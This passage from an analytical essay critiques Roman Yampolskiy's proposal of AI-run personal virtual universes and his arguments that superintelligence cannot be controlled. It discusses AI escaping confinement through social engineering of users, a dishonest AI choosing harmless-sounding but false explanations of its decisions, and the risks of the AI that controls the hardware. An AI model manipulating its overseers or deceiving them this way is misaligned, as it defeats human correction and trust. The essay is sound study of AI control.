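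Ziesche and Yampolskiy deny that pursuing virtual activities is an addiction, because a reason to live, unlike an addiction, does no harm. They also deny that it is "wireheading", meaning direct stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres, because users have to carry out the activity to get the feeling. They expect people who find the idea dystopian to get used to it, as people have with earlier technologies. They cite *Reality+* against the view that virtual activities must be meaningless.

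The reply about wireheading is good because it ties satisfaction to doing something, as Nozick wanted. The reply about addiction depends mostly on how they define addiction, and they concede that long hours in a virtual world could leave too little time for exercise and sleep. They want people to balance online and offline life, whereas the 2019 proposal would have people live entirely in simulations. People would probably get used to virtual lives, but that doesn't show those lives would be good, since people also get used to bad things.

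*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI risks that cites Yampolskiy, asks whether "artificially preserved meaning" can satisfy people's psychological needs. The answer may depend on how much of that meaning involves other people. Ziesche and Yampolskiy discuss a Japanese questionnaire that measures ikigai with nine statements, three of which concern other people: having an impact on someone, contributing to someone or to society, and being needed by something or someone. In their virtual worlds, simulated characters would supply this feedback, in whatever amount the AI found most satisfying for the user. A teacher with zombie pupils could then agree with all three statements and get an excellent score, although nobody had learned anything from her.

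Conscious pupils would make her teaching worthwhile, and Ziesche and Yampolskiy note that conscious digital minds would add a further kind of value to virtual worlds. But those pupils could also suffer, and the AI would have to weigh their wishes against hers. She could instead share a universe with other human users, who would really need her and learn from her, but they would first have to agree on conditions such as the temperature.

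## The assumption of a controllable AI, and Yampolskiy's later pessimism

The objections so far apply even if Yampolskiy's main assumption is true and the AI knows what its user values and acts on it. The proposal relies on this assumption for both the AI that runs each universe and the AI that looks after the machines the universes run on. Yampolskiy has since argued at length that nobody can control a superintelligence.

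### How far a failure would spread

Yampolskiy lists containment as a benefit of personal universes. If an AI fails, he writes, the existential risk is "limited to the simulated universe and its virtual inhabitants" and does not reach humanity as a whole.

This is plausible for mild failures. If the AI running Carla's universe misjudges how much adventure she wants, Carla has a bad time and Ana and Ben notice nothing. But once everyone has moved into a simulation, the users are all of humanity, and their AIs would probably share a design. Suppose each AI has a 1% chance of ruining its universe. If the failures are independent, about 80 million of 8 billion people lose their worlds, and the others might be able to rescue them. If the cause is a flaw that all the AIs share, the expected number of victims is the same, but there is a 99% chance that nobody loses their world and a 1% chance that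 everyone does at once.

Containment also requires each AI to stay inside its universe. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Safety, Possible Minds, and Simulated Worlds* (2018), six months before the proposal, Yampolskiy said that "long-term, you absolutely cannot confine a more intelligent system". He thought confinement was useful mainly for testing an AI that is still developing. Personal universes would confine an AI poorly, because users visit one another and come out to review recordings of their lives. An AI that controls everything its user sees would have an excellent chance of persuading that user to do something for it outside. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy said that merely observing a confined AI gives it a channel "enough for a social engineering attack", which works by manipulating people.

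The AI that runs base reality is not confined. It allocates resources between the universes, and robots feed and clean the users who have kept their living bodies. If this AI fails, everyone is in danger. It may not be the strongest AI, since Yampolskiy warns that competition between universes could cause conflicts that this AI could not resolve.

A simple program, rather than a superintelligence, might be able to keep the power on and allocate it by a fixed rule, and Yampolskiy accepts that engineers can verify small, predictable programs. But the program would also have to restrain the 8 billion superintelligences sharing that power if they misbehaved.

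Yampolskiy has conceded most of this. In Clearer Thinking's *Superintelligence and Consciousness* (2021), another podcast interview, he said that whoever controls the substrate "controls everything, your whole universe". He said personal universes move the control problem down to the substrate, where it is "not any easier". The containment claim therefore covers honest mistakes by an AI that stays contained, but not an AI that tries to escape or the one that controls the machines.

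### One person or eight billion

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy called aligning an AI with one person "a much easier problem" than aligning it with 8 billion. Having only one person to align with removes some difficulties. Nobody has to decide how to weigh one person's gains against another's, majority preferences can't form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no minority gets outvoted.

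Simulation also lets the AI reverse unwelcome changes, so it doesn't have to get everything right the first time. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) point out in *Impossibility Results in AI* that simulated worlds are easy to undo, which fits well with keeping a human "in the loop" to correct the AI.

But much of what makes alignment hard is there with a single user. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop, and describes four ways it could respond:

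- Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of the highway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a restroom and drives to a rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at the gym, because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

Even with only one passenger, it isn't obvious which car they should want. The car that follows orders literally is dangerous, and the more helpful a car is, the less its passenger decides. A universe that keeps adjusting to its user's personal CEV is probably closest to the car that drives to the gym.

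The AI also has to work out what its user wants. Brcic and Yampolskiy describe a proof that behaviour alone can't reveal this, because behaviour depends both on what people want and on how well they pursue it. Someone who loses at chess may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle which is true, so the AI needs further assumptions about how people make mistakes. Working out what a person wants is just as hard for one user as for each of 8 billion.

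It is also unclear which version of a person the AI should serve. The 2019 proposal aims at personal CEV, but by 2021 Yampolskiy was making fun of this kind of target. He told Clearer Thinking that a smarter, better-educated version of him might prefer wine and the theatre, whereas he himself likes "beer and circus", and he didn't care what that other person wanted. He also objected to an AI that predicts what people want now, comparing it to Facebook's algorithm, which leads people who click on flat-Earth videos to ever stranger ones. People are also bad at predicting what will satisfy them, and someone who dreams of a billion dollars may be disappointed to get it.

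This counts against the 2024 remark, which came without the assumption that value extraction works, but it doesn't refute the 2019 paper, which makes that assumption. An AI with one user avoids the moral problem of weighing people against each other, but making a superintelligence pursue the right goal, and keep pursuing it, is much the same engineering problem however many people it serves.

### The case that nobody can control a superintelligence

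Within six months of the proposal, Yampolskiy had written two papers on the limits of what people can know about advanced AI. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that people can't precisely and consistently predict what a smarter system will do, even if they know its goals. The proof is by contradiction. If a person could always predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.

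This result concerns an AI's specific actions and leaves room for predicting outcomes. A beginner can't predict a chess engine's moves but can safely predict losing to it, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical predictions can do better than chance. Likewise, the user of a personal universe needs to know that life there will stay good, but doesn't need to know what the AI will do next. The more serious worry is that the AI has the wrong goals, whereas the theorem is about unpredictability that remains even when people know its goals.

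In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Yampolskiy adds that advanced AIs could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations they could give. He later told Fridman that the only true explanation of a neural network's decision is the network itself, which is too large for anyone to take in. A shorter explanation leaves things out, like a list of the "Top 10 reasons you got fired". Brcic and Yampolskiy show how a dishonest AI could exploit this by choosing, from the many simple explanations that fit a decision, one that sounds harmless. A user who asked why their universe had changed might get a reassuring but false answer.

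*On Controllability of AI* brings these limits together. Yampolskiy asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He argues informally that people may give contradictory or malicious orders if they stay in charge, but lose control if the AI is in charge. He concludes that "neither option provides control and safety".

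The dilemma seems to overlook that people often hand over control and keep the right to take it back. A taxi passenger, for example, isn't driving but can ask to get out. Yampolskiy answered in the 2021 interview that handing power to something much smarter "may be a one-way change". The disagreement therefore seems to depend on whether users can reliably take control back. Delegation can be reasonably safe if they can, but otherwise everything depends on the AI's goals staying good.

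The paper also contains a formal proof, but it doesn't settle this question. According to Brcic and Yampolskiy, it rules out only perfect explicit control, using self-referential orders like "disobey this order", which nobody can carry out. They note that the same proof would show that people can't control one another, or even themselves, and they call for more research on implicit, aligned and delegated control. Personal universes would rely mainly on those forms.

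The question is therefore mostly how much safety is enough. In 2020 Yampolskiy held that the best anyone can hope for is "Safer AI", and that this is insufficient when humanity's existence is at stake. He told Fridman that if a system makes a billion decisions a second for a hundred years, something will go wrong. To keep the chance of even one error below 1% over those roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ decisions, the error rate per decision would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻²¹. No engineer could promise that. But most errors are not catastrophes, and people survive bad decisions every day by noticing and correcting them, so his argument works only if at least one error is one that nobody can correct.

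Yampolskiy thinks such an error will happen, and he gives his reasons in his 2024 book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*. One is that engineers who use software to verify an AI would then have to verify that software too, and an AI that rewrites its own code may no longer be the one they checked. He told Fridman that with superintelligence "we don't get a second chance", whereas in ordinary computer security, someone whose credit card is stolen can get a new one.

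The 2021 survey is less pessimistic than the works Yampolskiy wrote alone. Brcic and Yampolskiy rule out proofs of perfect safety but write that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable", and leave open how strong these would need to be. They also mention personal universes as "at least a conceptual (if not practical) tool" for dealing with the difficulties of aggregation.

Yampolskiy's 2020 paper quotes several researchers who think AI can be aligned well enough. One of them, Tobias Baumann, put the chance of success at about 90% on his own reasoning and about 80% after allowing for the views of others. Baumann argued that engineers can design an AI's goals and internal structure as they like, that only one of many possible approaches has to work, and that large resources will go into the problem once it becomes pressing. Yampolskiy replies that such estimates are personal opinions without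 rigorous argument. This is fair, although his own step from "not perfectly safe" to "not safe enough" is also a judgement. Baumann's figures still imply a 10% to 20% chance of failure, which is frightening if failure means extinction. Baumann was also talking about aligning AI with its operators, so if he is right, somebody still has to decide whose values the AI should serve, and Yampolskiy designed personal universes for that situation.

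### The 99.9% figure

The most famous number attached to Yampolskiy is a 99.9% chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Introducing him on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, Fridman put Yampolskiy's estimate at "99.99 and many more nines percent", with no time limit. When Fridman asked him for the probability, Yampolskiy asked about the time frame, and Fridman suggested a hundred years. Yampolskiy didn't give a number, but compared controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as perpetual motion. He said Fridman was really asking for the chance that the most complex software ever written would have no bugs on the first try and none for a century or more. News reports nevertheless gave his estimate as 99.9% within a hundred years.

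The figure was still circulating in June 2026, when VladTV ran an article headlined *AI Has a 99.9% Chance of Wiping Out Humanity*. The article gives no time span and doesn't quote Yampolskiy stating the number. It reports that he wants a moratorium on some kinds of superintelligence research until adequate safety measures exist.

A steady risk of about 6.7% a year adds up to a 99.9% risk over a hundred years. A 99.99% risk requires about 8.8% a year, so the extra nine matters less than it seems to. Many people who would find 99.9% absurd might not find 7% a year absurd for a world with superintelligent AI. They would be more likely to dispute that the risk stays steady. If people learn from early failures, or if a well-aligned AI helps to control later ones, the yearly risk could fall fast enough for humanity to have a good chance of surviving. Yampolskiy expects the opposite, because he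 thinks AI capabilities improve with more money and computing power but safety does not.

His estimate is also best read as assuming that somebody builds a superintelligence. He told Fridman that he sees no good long-term outcome "if we create general superintelligences", and a moratorium would make little sense if humanity were doomed either way. However, he isn't hopeful that the world will stop trying to build one.

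### Whether Yampolskiy changed his mind

Yampolskiy told Clearer Thinking in 2021 that he began his work on superintelligence "with a lot of belief that it can be done", but lost that belief as one component after another of a possible solution turned out to be impossible or very likely impossible. His account supports one possible reading of this history, that he proposed personal universes while he was hopeful and later gave up.

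But he seems to have lost much of that belief before he wrote the proposal. In a July 2018 interview with the Future of Life Institute, he said the "fundamental question of AI safety" was whether the control problem is solvable, and that he was working on a paper about it. He also said, "I don't have a solution whatsoever." In the same interview, he asked whether people might agree if each had a simulated universe where everything went according to their wishes: "You know it's a fake universe, but at least you're the king in it." So he already had both the idea and the doubt six months before the 2019 paper, in which he assumes that AI can be controlled.

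The main change afterwards was in Yampolskiy's confidence. In 2018 he treated whether the problem could be solved as an open question, but by 2020 he considered it "not solvable". He also turned against some details of the proposal. He mocked the idea of serving a wiser version of the user, and in 2020 he wrote that uploading human brains would replace humanity with what is essentially another species, although the 2019 paper offers emulation as one way to enter a personal universe. But he kept the central idea, and republished the paper in 2022 with its abstract almost unchanged.

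In the 2024 interview, he described personal universes to Fridman as "my solution" and less than eight minutes later said, "The only way to win this game is not to play it." The two statements are compatible if the first is about whose values an aligned AI should serve and the second is about whether anyone can build such an AI. He had separated these questions in 2021, when he said that people would no longer need to negotiate over what happens in their universes but that "everything else about control and who's in charge is still unsolved".

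The evidence therefore favours reading the proposal as an answer that Yampolskiy still holds, conditional on AI being controllable, rather than as a hope he abandoned. His wording does invite the other reading, since the paper's subtitle calls the proposal "A Solution" and he told Fridman that substrate alignment is the only thing left to solve. That remark makes substrate alignment sound like a detail, but by his own account it contains the whole control problem.

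His position on pausing AI is conditional in the same way. He would stop development until engineers can, among other things, explain how a system works, predict its intermediate steps and control it. He expects they never will, in which case the pause would become a permanent ban and there would be no superintelligence to run personal universes. If he is wrong and development resumes, they will need to answer the question his 2019 paper addressed, which is how to align an AI with many people whose values conflict.
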